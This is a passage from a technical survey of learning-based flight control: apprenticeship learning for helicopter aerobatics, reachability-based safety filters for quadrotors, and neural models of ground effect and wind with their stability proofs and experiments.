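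*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) then reported the first autonomous flip and roll at low speed. The group had written the target trajectories by hand, and the helicopter flew the flips and rolls reliably, but only at a novice's level. The tic-toc, in which the helicopter swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum with its tail towards the ground, failed repeatedly because nobody could write down a trajectory for it that the helicopter was physically able to fly.

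### From several imperfect flights to one trajectory

The new method began with about 20 minutes of ordinary flight. The pilot moved each stick in sudden steps while a computer recorded the helicopter's state and the pilot's commands 100 times a second. The group fitted a crude model f to these data and reused it for every manoeuvre.

The pilot then demonstrated the desired manoeuvre about ten times, and the group kept roughly the best five recordings. None was perfect, but the errors differed from flight to flight, so the recordings together contained information about the manoeuvre he had intended. *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (Coates, Abbeel and Ng, 2008) first showed how to extract it. Simply averaging the recordings does not work. If one flip runs half a turn ahead of another, the helicopter is upright in one recording while upside down in the other, and the average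 resembles neither and would not obey the laws of motion.

They instead treated each recording as a distorted copy of a hidden trajectory z, the one that the pilot was trying to fly:

zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ) + βₜ + noise

yⱼ = z_τ(j) + δⱼ + noise

Here zₜ contains the intended state and stick positions at step t, and βₜ is a correction to the crude model that can change only slowly along the trajectory. In the second equation, yⱼ is the j-th sample of a recording, τ(j) is the step of the intended manoeuvre it belongs to, and δⱼ is the gradual drift in position that even an expert finds hard to avoid. The hidden trajectory has twice as many steps as an average recording. Successive samples may advance by one, two or three of these steps, to account for parts of the manoeuvre that the pilot flew too fast or too slowly.

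The algorithm has to estimate both the trajectory and the timing, and each depends on the other. It starts with a provisional timing and estimates the trajectory with a Kalman smoother, a standard method for noisy measurements. It then uses dynamic time warping, a technique from speech recognition, to match every recording to that trajectory and improve the timing. It repeats these two steps until the result stops changing. The procedure is not guaranteed to find the best solution, but it worked well in the experiments.

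The group could also add advice like an instructor gives a beginner, such as that a flip should stay in one place or that a loop should lie in a vertical plane. The loops the algorithm inferred were rounder and more consistent than the pilot's, even though the group had not specified that loops should be round.

### Local models and control along the path

Once the recordings were aligned, the group fitted a separate model for each moment t of the manoeuvre. A sample from moment t′ received the weight

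W(t′) = exp(−(t − t′)²/σ²)

with σ between one and two seconds. If σ is one second, a sample from one second away counts 37 per cent as much as one from the moment itself, and a sample from two seconds away counts less than 2 per cent. This partly makes up for the missing airflow. The pilot reached a given point of the manoeuvre by similar movements each time, so the air around the helicopter was probably in a similar state as well. Such a model is accurate only near the demonstrated path.

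For control, the group used an extension of the linear quadratic regulator, which minimises a total cost of the form

Σ (eₜᵀQeₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ)

where eₜ is the deviation from the target trajectory, uₜ is the control effort, and the matrices Q and R determine how much each matters. For linear dynamics, a calculation that runs backwards from the end of the manoeuvre gives the best feedback rule exactly. Helicopter dynamics are nonlinear, so the algorithm approximates them by linear ones around a predicted flight, solves that problem, predicts the flight again and repeats.

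A solution computed before take-off becomes unreliable if wind pushes the helicopter off its path. A computer on the ground therefore repeated the calculation 20 times a second during the flight, each time starting from the helicopter's estimated current state and covering the next two seconds. The computer used the pre-flight solution to estimate the cost after those two seconds, and fell back on that solution whenever the new calculation failed to converge. In a wind of about 20 mph, one helicopter drifted so far during a tic-toc that it had to turn 90 degrees to get back. Abbeel and colleagues report that it could not have recovered without the repeated calculation.

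### The flights

Two competition-class helicopters, each weighing about 5 kg, flew flips, rolls, loops, tic-tocs and two airshows that combined many manoeuvres without a pause. The tic-toc succeeded on the first attempt, although the hand-written approach had failed at it. Teaching a new manoeuvre took less than an hour.

On its first autonomous run through one airshow, the helicopter had a root mean square position error of 3.29 metres. The group added data from autonomous flights to the model, and the error fell to 1.75 metres. The helicopter also flew "chaos", a manoeuvre in which it flips repeatedly while spinning about its vertical axis, here at 320 degrees per second. The pilot had demonstrated only flips. A modified controller controlled the plane of the rotor and ignored which way the nose pointed.

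Coates and colleagues reported that the computer outperformed the pilot's demonstrations in every case. The 2010 paper makes a slightly weaker claim, that the controllers flew as well as the pilot and often better. It bases the comparison on plotted flight paths and on the opinion of the pilot, who agreed that the computer had flown better than he had. The plots show how closely each flight followed the inferred trajectory, which favours a controller whose task was to follow it, but they are still good evidence of consistency.

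The group also tested autorotation, the emergency procedure after an engine failure. The helicopter descends so that air flowing through the rotor keeps it turning, then uses the energy stored in the rotor to soften the landing. The computer held the rotor near 1,150 revolutions per minute during the descent, began to slow the helicopter 9 metres above the ground, and levelled it at half a metre. All 25 landings were gentle, with no damage. By the 3/n rule, 25 successes make a failure rate above about 12 per cent implausible, if the trials were independent and conditions stay the same.

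### The theorem on apprenticeship learning

The theorem of Abbeel and Ng concerns a simpler procedure:

1. A teacher performs the task several times while the learner records the states and commands.
2. The learner fits a model to all the data so far and computes a policy that is nearly the best possible in that model.
3. It tries this policy on the real system. If the policy does about as well as the teacher, the learner stops. Otherwise it adds the new data and returns to step 2.

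The learner never tries a command merely to find out what it does. Abbeel and Ng measure success by the utility of a policy π, its expected total reward over a trial of H steps:

U(π) = E[R(s₀) + R(s₁) + … + R(s_H)]

Each reward R lies between zero and a known maximum R_max. The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy satisfies

U(π) ≥ U(π_teacher) − α

and that the number of rounds is at most polynomial in 1/α, 1/δ, H, R_max and the size of the problem. The designer chooses the tolerance α and the failure probability δ. The numbers of demonstrations and of test trials per policy must be large enough, but polynomial numbers suffice for these too.

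The theorem assumes that the designer knows everything about the task except the dynamics. These must either involve a finite number of states and commands or have the form

xₖ₊₁ = Aφ(xₖ) + Buₖ + wₖ

where φ is a known function, A and B are unknown matrices, and w is random noise with a normal distribution. The teacher need not be good, as long as the first data make the model accurate for at least one good policy.

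The proof uses the teacher to limit how often the learner can fail. With enough demonstrations, the model correctly predicts the teacher's utility. The learner could have copied the teacher, so the policy it chooses must do at least about as well in the model. If that policy does clearly worse in reality, the model has overestimated it. The policy must then have visited, with non-negligible probability, states where the model is wrong, and the trial has supplied data about those states. This can happen only a limited number of times before the model has no such errors left. For the matrix form, Abbeel and Ng also had to prove that data from bad policies cannot make the model's predictions about the teacher wrong, and their proof holds even if an adversary chooses the additional data.

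A polynomial bound can still be enormous. For finite problems with |S| states and |A| commands, the proof requires at least

4096 |S|³ |A| H⁵ R_max³ / α³ × log(256 H² R_max |S|³ |A| / (δα))

demonstrations. For a toy problem with ten states, two commands, ten steps, R_max = 1, α = 1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 17 trillion. The Stanford group used about five for each manoeuvre. The theorem helps to explain why the procedure can work, but it can't tell an engineer how many flights to plan.

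### Why a good average does not rule out a crash

Suppose a helicopter earns one point for every second in the air, up to 100, and the teacher always earns 100. A policy that crashes at take-off on one flight in twenty and otherwise flies perfectly has a utility of 95, so it satisfies the theorem with α = 5.

The designer could instead award one point for finishing a flight intact and zero otherwise. Utility then equals the probability of not crashing, and α limits how much more often the final policy crashes than the teacher does. But the required number of demonstrations grows slightly faster than 1/α³, so reducing α from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies that number by more than a million.

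Even then, the guarantee would cover only the final policy. During learning, the model improves when a policy does worse than predicted, for example by crashing. The theorem allows a crash in every round before the last. It also allows each trial to start afresh, which in practice would mean replacing the helicopter after each crash.

Abbeel and Ng argued from practical experience that their procedure was safe. None of the dozens of policies they had flown had deliberately jerked the helicopter about in the way that caused the first crash. A policy that aims for high reward is unlikely to do so, but it can still crash if the model wrongly predicts that a manoeuvre will earn high reward.

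The real helicopter probably did not satisfy the assumptions anyway. One of them is that some set of parameters makes the model correct, which Abbeel and colleagues wrote in 2010 was "highly unlikely to hold true" for the real helicopter. They also had no formal proof that the aerobatic controller was robust. The linear quadratic method comes with certain stability margins, but that analysis does not explicitly cover changes in mass, engine, air density or servos. Based on many successful flights and simulations, they judged the controller nearly as reliable as a human pilot for most manoeuvres, and remarked that human pilots offer no other guarantee either.

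### The pilot who could take over

During the flights, a safety pilot held an ordinary hobby transmitter and could take over from the computer to protect the helicopter. The computer sent its commands through a port on the transmitter that instructors normally use to train beginners. The commands reached the helicopter only while the pilot held down a switch. If the pilot let go, the transmitter sent the positions of the pilot's own sticks instead.

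The pilot thus acted as a safety filter, using human judgement instead of a value function or a barrier function. This required no model of the airflow. But a takeover helps only if the pilot can still recover the helicopter, and nobody had computed the set of states from which that was possible. Speed makes recovery harder. At the spin rate of the chaos manoeuvre, the helicopter turns another 160 degrees if the pilot needs half a second to react.

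Fisac and colleagues use the Stanford flights as their helicopter example when they object to manual protection. They base their warning about handoffs on research on unmanned aircraft, not on any accident at Stanford, where the first crash happened under manual control. Conditions at Stanford were also favourable, since the pilot had a single helicopter to watch and a tank of fuel lasted only about eight minutes. Test drivers in autonomous cars have to stay alert for much longer.

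Their other complaint, that such protection does not transfer to other robots, is harder to answer. A human fallback requires someone who can already operate the robot by hand, attends every trial, and can recover the robot during a failure. Fisac and colleagues wanted protection without such a person, so they used reachability analysis to compute when a safety system must override a quadrotor's controller as it learns.

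## A quadrotor that learns to fly without crashing

The method began with Jeremy Gillula and Claire Tomlin, who wrapped a learning controller inside a second controller that takes over when the worst possible disturbance could cause a failure. *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis* (Gillula, 2013) describes a test in which a quadrotor had to keep a ground vehicle in view while learning to predict its movements. The designers knew only the limits of those movements, so the safety controller always guarded against the worst movements those limits allowed.

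To restrict the learner less, Gillula and Tomlin used flight data to estimate how large the disturbance could be in different states (*Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, 2012). They periodically recomputed the safe set while a quadrotor learned to control its altitude, and the learned controller outperformed their hand-tuned one. Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues objected that this approach had no principled way to handle noise, outliers and states without measurements (*Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, 2014). They estimated the disturbance with a Gaussian process and added a check that compares the model with the quadrotor's real motion during flight. Fisac and colleagues developed both ideas further in a 2017 preprint, which became a journal article in 2019.

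### A game between controller and disturbance

Fisac and colleagues describe the quadrotor by its altitude x₁ and its vertical speed x₂:

x₁′ = x₂

x₂′ = k_T u + k₀ − 9.8 + d(x)

The command u runs from 0 (no thrust) to 1 (full thrust). The constants k_T and k₀ come from putting the quadrotor on a scale and measuring how much lighter it became at different thrust settings. The disturbance d(x) is an acceleration that covers everything the model leaves out, and it may vary with the state. The constraint set contains the states with an altitude between 0 (the floor) and 2.8 metres (the ceiling). The function l(x) is the distance to the floor or the ceiling, whichever is nearer, and is negative outside that range.

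V(x) is again the smallest future value of l in the game between controller and disturbance. If the controller can win against the worst disturbance within the bound, it can also win against any other disturbance within it, including gusts of wind that aren't chosen to oppose it.

For a flight that ends at time T, V satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

min{ l(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∂V/∂x · f(x, u, d) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)

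Here f is the right-hand side of the equations of motion. The smaller of the two terms is zero, so neither can be negative, and the first term therefore implies that V never exceeds the present margin l. The second term is the rate at which V changes while both players make their best moves. If the worst moment of the flight still lies ahead, V is smaller than the present margin and this rate must be zero, because the smallest margin ahead stays the same until the robot reaches it. As T grows, V stops depending on time inside the safe set and becomes the function V(x) that the filter uses.

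A computer solves the equation backwards in time. Akametalu (2018), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems*, gives a version in discrete steps, which starts with V = l and repeats the following update at every point of a grid:

V_new(x) = min{ l(x), max_u min_d V_old(x + Δt · f(x, u, d)) }

Each round looks one time step further ahead. Suppose that full thrust gives the quadrotor a net upward acceleration of 5 m/s² after gravity, and that the disturbance can reduce this by up to 1.5 m/s². A quadrotor that is 0.3 metres above the floor and falling at 2 m/s starts with a margin of 0.3 metres. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the first round lowers V to 0.1, because the quadrotor drops 0.2 metres before full thrust slows it noticeably. The second round makes V negative. With finer steps and more rounds, V settles at −0.27, so the quadrotor needs another 27 centimetres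 to stop.

The calculation also gives the safest command, the u that attains the maximum. For a quadrotor falling towards the floor, this is full thrust. The filter passes the learned command while V(x) > 0 and applies the safest one otherwise. At the boundary of the safe set, any command that keeps V from falling would be enough, but Fisac and colleagues use the safest one because it is predicted to raise V the most, which leaves some room for errors in the model.

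### What happens when the bound is wrong

For a quadrotor that is falling at speed v and far from the ceiling, V has a simple formula. If D is the assumed limit on the disturbance and h is the height, then

V = h − v²/(2(5 − D))

The last term is the height that the quadrotor needs to stop. At 2 m/s, it depends on D as follows:

| Assumed limit D | Deceleration that remains | Height at which the filter acts | Outcome if the true disturbance is 2 m/s² downwards |
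|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² | 0.57 m | Hits the floor at 0.76 m/s |
| 0.5 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² | 0.44 m | Hits the floor at 1.15 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 0.67 m | Just stops at the floor |

If measurements justify lowering the bound from 1.5 to 0.5 m/s², the quadrotor gains 13 centimetres of airspace at this speed. But if the true disturbance is 2 m/s², it needs 0.67 metres to stop, and a filter using either bound acts too late even though it follows its rule exactly.

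### Why one good level set is enough

Fisac and colleagues' theorem requires the bound to hold only on one level set of V, the states where V = a. The proof first shows that on this level set, the safest command keeps V from falling for every disturbance within the bound. Otherwise the second term of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation would be negative and V would not have settled. The proof then uses the fact that the state moves continuously, so V cannot drop below a unless the robot passes through the level set.

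Suppose the bound of 1.5 m/s² is correct down to a height of 0.3 metres, but an air current below this height pushes the quadrotor down at 2 m/s². A filter that waits until V = 0 applies full thrust at 0.57 metres. In the worst case, the quadrotor is still falling at 1.45 m/s when it enters the current, and it hits the floor at about 0.55 m/s. A filter that acts at V = 0.3 applies full thrust at 0.87 metres, and the quadrotor stops before it reaches the current, so the model's error below 0.3 metres does not affect it.

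The designer cannot tell from the theorem which of the infinitely many level sets to use. In this example, someone would have to know about the air current in advance, or the quadrotor would have to detect it in time.

### Learning the bound from flight data

After sending a command, the computer can measure the disturbance. It calculates the quadrotor's actual acceleration from successive measurements of the state, then subtracts the acceleration that the model predicts for that command. The difference is one noisy sample of d(x).

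A Gaussian process turns these samples into an estimate for every state. Fisac and colleagues assume that the disturbances at two states x and x′ are related through the function

k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp(−½ (x − x′)ᵀ L⁻¹ (x − x′))

where L determines how quickly the relation weakens as altitude or speed changes. A sample taken at 1 metre therefore provides much information about the disturbance at 1.1 metres and less about the disturbance near the floor. The computer chooses σ_f, L and the noise level so that they fit the data as well as possible. At each state the process gives an estimate m(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), and the new bound is the interval

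m(x) − 1.96 σ(x) ≤ d(x) ≤ m(x) + 1.96 σ(x)

which contains the disturbance with 95 per cent probability if the assumptions about the process are right. For example, if the estimate is −0.2 m/s² and the standard deviation is 0.15, the interval runs from −0.49 to 0.09. The worst downward disturbance is then about 0.5 m/s², as in the second row of the table.

The 95 per cent probability applies to each state separately, but the theorem requires the bound to hold along a whole level set. If the errors at 25 states on the level set were independent, the bound would have only a 28 per cent chance of holding at all of them. Disturbances at neighbouring states are similar, so the real chance is higher, but it can still be well below 95 per cent. A model fitted to a few seconds of flight can also underestimate how quickly the disturbance changes between states, which makes its intervals too narrow.

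### Checking the bound during the flight

Repeating the Gaussian process regression and recalculating V after every measurement would take too long, so the quadrotor flies for a while with a V based on older data. A faster check has to detect when new measurements contradict that V.

Akametalu and colleagues first did this with a reliability margin, which is 1 if the measured disturbance lies in the middle of the interval, 0 at its edge and negative outside. When the margin falls to 0.1, the computer records the current value of V and from then on applies the safest command at that value and below. With a bound of ±1.5 m/s², this happens when the disturbance reaches 1.35 m/s². If later measurements come close to the edge at higher values of V, the permitted region shrinks again and stays smaller until the computer has calculated a new model. The robot provably remains safe if the margin is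 still positive when the check first triggers and the bound holds along at least one level set between V = 0 and the current value.

Akametalu and colleagues tested the method on a quadrotor with a disturbance bound ten times smaller than their earlier, conservative one. Without the check, the quadrotor left the computed safe set several times and hit the ground twice. With the check, it retreated to the state with the highest value of V and waited there for a new model. The theorem did not cover this flight, because the measured disturbance was outside the bound from the start and the margin was already negative. The retreat was the best available response, as they described it.

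Fisac and colleagues replaced the reliability margin with a probability. Ideally, the computer would calculate the global confidence

γ(x) = P(for some a between 0 and V(x), the bound holds at every state with V = a)

from all measurements so far, and apply the safest command when γ drops to a chosen threshold. The theorem would then guarantee that the robot stays safe for all time with at least that probability. But a level set contains infinitely many states, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 of them at once. Even this approximation was demanding for a computer on board a small robot.

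In flight they used the local confidence instead:

λ(x) = P(the bound holds at the current state x)

In the earlier example, the interval ran from −0.49 to 0.09 around an estimate of −0.2. If new measurements move the estimate to −0.4 and the standard deviation stays at 0.15, the probability that the disturbance lies in the old interval falls from 95 to 73 per cent. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the quadrotor would switch to the safest command. Control returns to the learner once the probability recovers, for instance because the quadrotor has climbed out of the disturbed region.

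The local check guarantees much less than the global one. The safest command keeps V from falling at that moment with probability at least λ(x), but this bound may not hold at the next state. Fisac and colleagues call the local check a useful heuristic. It implies safety for all time only if a suitable level set exists.

### From free fall to rough tracking

In the first flight, a Pelican quadrotor had to learn to alternate between hovering at 1.5 metres and at 0.1 metres. The learned controller calculated the thrust as a weighted sum of quantities such as the position error and the speed. A policy gradient algorithm started with all weights at zero and adjusted them step by step to reduce the tracking cost. The disturbance bound was ±1.5 m/s² everywhere. The Gaussian process and the check were switched off, so this flight tested only the basic rule.

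The quadrotor started in mid-air and fell because the controller commanded no thrust. When it reached the boundary of the safe set, the filter applied full thrust and the quadrotor came to a hover just above the floor. The learner regained control whenever V rose above zero again, and at first it usually failed. After about 40 seconds the quadrotor climbed towards the target, and after about 60 seconds it followed the target roughly. From then on, the filter intervened only during the fast descents.

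The long phase near the floor shows a cost of the method. The algorithm learns from the consequences of its own commands, so it learns little while the filter is overriding them. Akametalu and colleagues had already proposed a remedy, which is to add the penalty

−c log(V(x) − V_L)

to the learner's cost, where c is a positive weight and V_L is the value at which the filter takes over. The penalty grows without limit as the robot approaches the boundary of the permitted region, so the learner has a reason to stay away from it. In a simulation, a cart on a track one metre long had to swing a pole upright. With the penalty, the filter intervened less often and the learner completed the task sooner. But the designer has to change the learning algorithm to include the penalty.

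### A safe set that changes during the flight

The second flight used the same target altitudes and the same initial bound, but started with weights that the researchers had tuned by hand. This time the computer updated the bound. After 10 seconds it had enough data for a first Gaussian process model, and it took about 2 seconds to calculate the new safe set.

This set was too large. Soon after the quadrotor began to use it, the measured disturbances repeatedly approached the edge of the learned bound. The local confidence fell, and the safest command made the quadrotor climb instead of following the target to the floor. A second model, based on the first 20 seconds of flight, gave a safe set larger than the original one but smaller than the faulty one. The quadrotor resumed its task, and the check did not intervene again.

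Earlier methods assumed that each newly learned safe set would lie within the true one. The flight is good evidence that a learned set can be wrong for a time without causing a crash, as long as something detects the error. Fisac and colleagues also found that the last safe set they computed contained the whole trajectory, including the part flown before they computed it.

### The fan test

For the third experiment, they used a Hummingbird, a lighter quadrotor that is more agile and more sensitive to wind. It followed a slow up-and-down motion with a disturbance bound of ±2 m/s², which was ample for flight in still air. After about 45 seconds, they switched on a fan on the floor that blew sideways and slightly upwards at the quadrotor. The wind was strongest near the floor. The quadrotor had to use part of its thrust to hold its sideways position, and this appeared in the vertical model as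 an unknown force.

The quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly without the check. With it, the quadrotor detected the discrepancy as it descended, climbed away and avoided the disturbed region for the rest of the flight. The computer did not recalculate the safe set in this test, so the difference was due to the check alone.

This flight is the most convincing of the three because the bound was cautious by ordinary standards and still failed. It also went beyond the theory, which treats d as a fixed function of the state, because the fan changed that function mid-flight. Fisac and colleagues suggest giving recent measurements more weight when conditions change slowly, but switching on a fan is a sudden change. The check probably worked because the air current grew stronger towards the floor, so the quadrotor received a warning while it still had room to stop. No check based on measurements could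 give the same warning if a disturbance appeared at full strength 20 centimetres above the floor.

Fisac and colleagues published one trajectory with the check and one without it. The two trajectories are enough to demonstrate the mechanism, but they provide little evidence of how often the check would fail.

### What the two-state model leaves out

The proof models the quadrotor as a point that moves up and down. A separate controller on board kept the real quadrotor level and in place, and the fan test showed that sideways and vertical motion can affect each other. The theory also assumes that the computer knows the state exactly. In the laboratory, motion capture cameras around the room measured the quadrotor's position, and a laptop ran the learning and safety controllers and sent commands by radio. A drone outdoors would have to estimate its altitude with its own sensors, and the proof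 doesn't cover errors in that estimate.

In the model, thrust follows the command immediately. Akametalu and colleagues had used a third state for the speed of the rotors, which responded with a time constant of 0.15 seconds. A quadrotor falling at 2 m/s drops 30 centimetres in that time, more than half of the 57 centimetres that the example allows for stopping. In the two-state model, the disturbance bound has to account for this delay. But the effect of the delay depends on previous commands as well as the current state, so d(x) cannot describe it exactly. In *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, Shih, Meier and Rai make the related objection that the Berkeley method assumes the disturbance does not depend on the command, an assumption that robot arms easily violate.

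The proof also assumes that the filter acts at the exact moment V reaches zero, but the computer works in steps. In the 2014 flights it updated the altitude command 30 times a second, and at 2 m/s a quadrotor falls almost 7 centimetres between updates. The values of V are also approximate because they are computed on a grid. A common remedy for such errors is to require V ≥ ε for some small positive ε. In the falling example, ε = 0.1 would make the filter act 10 centimetres higher.

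### More than two states

The grid is the main obstacle to using the method on a complete quadrotor. Akametalu considers grid methods generally impractical above six states, and his own examples have between two and four. Shih and colleagues cite a calculation with four states that took three days, so a quadrotor could not recompute such a safe set in flight before its battery ran out.

If parts of the robot's motion do not affect each other, the computer can treat them separately, which is called decomposition. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* applies decomposition to a ten-state model of a quadrotor near hover.

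The 2021 paper splits the model's ten states into three parts, one with two states and two with four each. At 100 points per coordinate, the full grid would need 10²⁰ points, while the three smaller grids need about 200 million in total. The result is exact if each part's motion does not depend on the other parts. Treating the parts as independent is a reasonable approximation near hover, but not during a flip, when tilting the quadrotor redirects its entire thrust.

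The same work also speeds up the updates. When the disturbance bound changes, the computer starts from the old V instead of from l, a technique called warm-starting. If the new bound is wider, the calculation still converges to the exact V. If it is narrower, the calculation may stop at a safe set that is smaller than necessary, which restricts the robot but does not endanger it. Starting with a coarse grid and refining it later also saves time, and the results are still either exact or overly cautious.

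Neural networks can replace the grid altogether, at the price of the proof. Shih and colleagues train a safety policy by reinforcement learning with the update

Q(x, u) ← (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max_u′ Q(x′, u′) }

where Q is the estimated value of command u in state x, x′ is the next state, and γ, here a number slightly below 1, makes repeated updates converge. They train the policy for many different values of quantities such as the robot's mass. During operation, the computer estimates these quantities from the robot's motion and simulates the safety policy from the current state. If the simulated robot keeps a sufficient margin, the real one may carry out any command. In simulation, the method reliably kept a quadrotor with eight states away from obstacles.

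Part of the guarantee still holds, because the best possible policy does at least as well as the learned one. The simulated margin therefore never overestimates what the robot could achieve under the same dynamics over the same period. But the simulation covers only a limited time and a sample of possible dynamics, and a collision may happen outside either. DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, instead trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation at randomly chosen states. A small average error at those states does not rule out a large error at another one. Testing can bound how common such errors are. If 10,000 simulations from random states that the network classifies as safe produce no failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.03 per cent on the failure rate. This statistical evidence about a simulator is weaker than the worst-case guarantee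 that a grid provides for its model.

Other researchers give up the largest possible safe set so that they can still prove safety for more complex motion. *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates* (2017) combines a barrier function with a Gaussian process to guarantee, with high probability, the safety of a quadrotor moving in three dimensions. It reduces computation by checking the barrier condition at fewer states in regions where the model is more certain. *Learning Disturbances Online for Risk-Aware Control* (2023) learns only the size of the difference between predicted and actual motion, and needed less than a minute of flight data.

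*Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees* (2026) uses learned models of the unknown forces and torques to limit how far a quadrotor strays from its planned path. A more accurate model allows lower feedback gains for the same tracking accuracy, which makes the thrust less abrupt. The limit on tracking error prevents collisions only if the planned path stays at least that far from every obstacle, so the planner has to provide the safety margin that V supplies in the Berkeley method.

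## Neural networks that model wind and ground effect

The Berkeley quadrotor used its learned model of the disturbance to decide when to override the learner, whereas a group at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) used such a model to cancel the disturbance. Their neural network predicts only the aerodynamic force that the physics model misses. A conventional controller subtracts this prediction from the force it commands from the rotors. The stability proof is about that controller, and it allows for errors in the network's prediction as long as they stay bounded.

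### Learning the ground effect

Near the ground, the air under the rotors gives a drone extra lift, which makes it hard to land precisely. The usual formulas for this ground effect assume steady airflow, which a descending drone does not have. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Lander*, learned the force from flight data instead. They write the drone's motion as

m v′ = mg + f_u + f_a

where m is the mass, v the velocity and g gravity. The thrust f_u follows from the motor speeds and a bench test, and f_a is the remaining aerodynamic force. Every moment of flight provides a sample of f_a, as it did of the Berkeley quadrotor's disturbance. An expert pilot flew a 1.47 kg drone by hand for 350 seconds, mostly at heights between 5 cm and 1.5 metres. A network with four hidden layers then learned to predict f_a from the height, velocity, orientation and motor commands.

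The controller combines the position error p̃ and its rate of change in one quantity, s = p̃′ + Λp̃, where Λ is a positive gain. If s is zero, the position error decays exponentially. The controller demands the thrust

f_u = m v_r′ − K s − mg − f̂_a

where v_r = v − s is the target velocity corrected for the position error, K is a second gain and f̂_a is the network's prediction. Substituting this into the equation of motion gives

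m s′ = −K s + (f_a − f̂_a)

so s shrinks until only the prediction error sustains it.

### Why the proof limits the network's slope

The Lipschitz constant of a network is the smallest number L for which

‖f̂(x) − f̂(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

holds for all pairs of inputs. It limits how fast the output can change with the input. The proof needs such a limit because the motor command depends on the predicted force, which in turn depends on the motor command. Shi and colleagues resolve this circle by putting the previous command into the network to calculate the next one.

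Suppose a drone needs 15 newtons of lift, and the network predicts that ground effect adds 0.2 newtons for each newton of thrust. The controller sets each thrust command to 15 newtons minus the ground effect predicted for the previous command. Starting from 15, the next commands are 12, 12.6 and 12.48 newtons, and they settle at 12.5. If the network predicted 1.2 newtons per newton, the commands would be −3, 18.6 and −7.3, and would keep swinging more widely. In general, the commands settle if the network's Lipschitz constant, L, times the most that converting forces to motor commands can magnify a difference, is below 1.

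Shi and colleagues use spectral normalisation to limit the network's Lipschitz constant, L. A layer with weight matrix W can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most σ(W), the largest singular value of W, and the activation function they use never stretches it further. L is therefore at most the product of these factors. A network with four hidden layers has five weight matrices, so if each can double a difference, the whole network may multiply it by 32. During training, the algorithm rescales every matrix so that the product equals a chosen limit. In their 2026 tutorial, Schoellig and colleagues list Lipschitz bounds among the ways to prove stability with a neural model of the dynamics. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) penalises large spectral norms when training a network to correct a simulator, which discourages steep slopes but does not rule them out.

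With the limit in place, the theorem says that the position error converges exponentially to a ball with radius

ε_m / (Λ(K − Lρ))

where ε_m is the largest prediction error and ρ limits how much the command changes in one step, relative to s. For example, with ε_m = 0.5 newtons, Λ = 2, K = 5 and Lρ = 1, the radius is about 6 cm.

If the assumption about ρ is taken literally, a drone that is exactly on its path cannot change its thrust, although a curved path may require it to. In support of the assumption, Shi and colleagues show only that the change stays below a small constant c. The proof also works with this weaker condition, but the radius becomes (ε_m + Lc)/(ΛK).

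The assumption about ε_m matters more, because it has to cover every state and command the drone might encounter, and the data cover only one flight. If the true force has Lipschitz constant L_f, the prediction error at a distance r from a training sample can exceed the error at that sample by up to (L + L_f)r. With both constants at 2 newtons per m/s, a descent 1 m/s faster than any in the data could add an error of 4 newtons, more than a quarter of this drone's weight. Shi and colleagues support their assumption with the empirical observation that such networks generalise well to similar data.

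### Landing and flying over a table

The drone took off to a height of one metre and landed again, ten times with each controller. The network reduced the height error that ground effect caused at the end of the landing from 13 cm to about zero, and cut sideways drift by as much as 90 per cent. In a second test, the drone flew an ellipse that passed close above a table and out over its edge, where ground effect suddenly disappears. A network trained on additional flights near the table reduced the height error from 15.3 to 2.7 cm.

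Only the network with the limit on its slope showed a clear edge of the table, although such a limit might be expected to blur it. The other network had probably fitted noise in the data. Shi and colleagues also report that flying without the limit could produce unexpected commands that led to a crash. They do not say how often this happened, so the report supports using the limit but does not show how much it helps.

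### Features for every wind and coefficients for one

A fixed network cannot compensate for changing wind unless it receives some information about the wind. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, split the missing force into two factors:

f(x, w) ≈ φ(x) a(w)

The network φ turns the drone's velocity, orientation and motor commands into four numbers, called features. Twelve coefficients a, four for each direction in space, describe the current wind w. The network stays fixed during flight, and the controller adapts only the coefficients.

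For training, a 2.6 kg quadrotor flew random paths for two minutes at each of six steady wind speeds, from 0 to 6.1 m/s. These 12 minutes of flight produced 36,000 samples. The algorithm repeatedly picks a wind speed, finds the best coefficients for one batch of samples from that wind speed, and then adjusts the network so that the same coefficients also predict another batch.

A drone leans into the wind, so the network could identify each wind from the drone's tilt and memorise a separate output for it. The coefficients would then carry little information about the wind, and the network would be wrong if the drone tilted the same way in a different wind. To prevent this, O'Connell and colleagues trained a second network to predict the wind from the first network's features, while training the first to make that prediction difficult.

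In flight, the coefficients change according to

â′ = −λâ − Pφᵀ(φâ − y)/R + Pφᵀs

where y is the measured missing force, R reflects the noise in it, and P is a step size that the controller adjusts automatically. The first term is the leak from the repaired adaptive laws of the X-15 discussion. The second reduces the prediction error and the third responds to the tracking error.

### What determines the size of the error ball

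As in the basic adaptive law, the Lyapunov function counts both the tracking error and the error in the coefficients, ã = â − a:

V = m s² + ãᵀP⁻¹ã

The third term of the update cancels the product of s and ã in the rate of change of V. The other terms make both errors shrink, and what remains is

(√V)′ ≤ −α√V + D

where α is a positive rate and D collects the sources of error. Whenever √V exceeds D/α it falls, and the excess decays at least as fast as e^(−αt). The tracking error therefore converges exponentially to a ball whose radius is at most the largest value over time of

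C₁‖d‖ + C₂‖ε‖ + C₃(λ‖a‖ + ‖a′‖)

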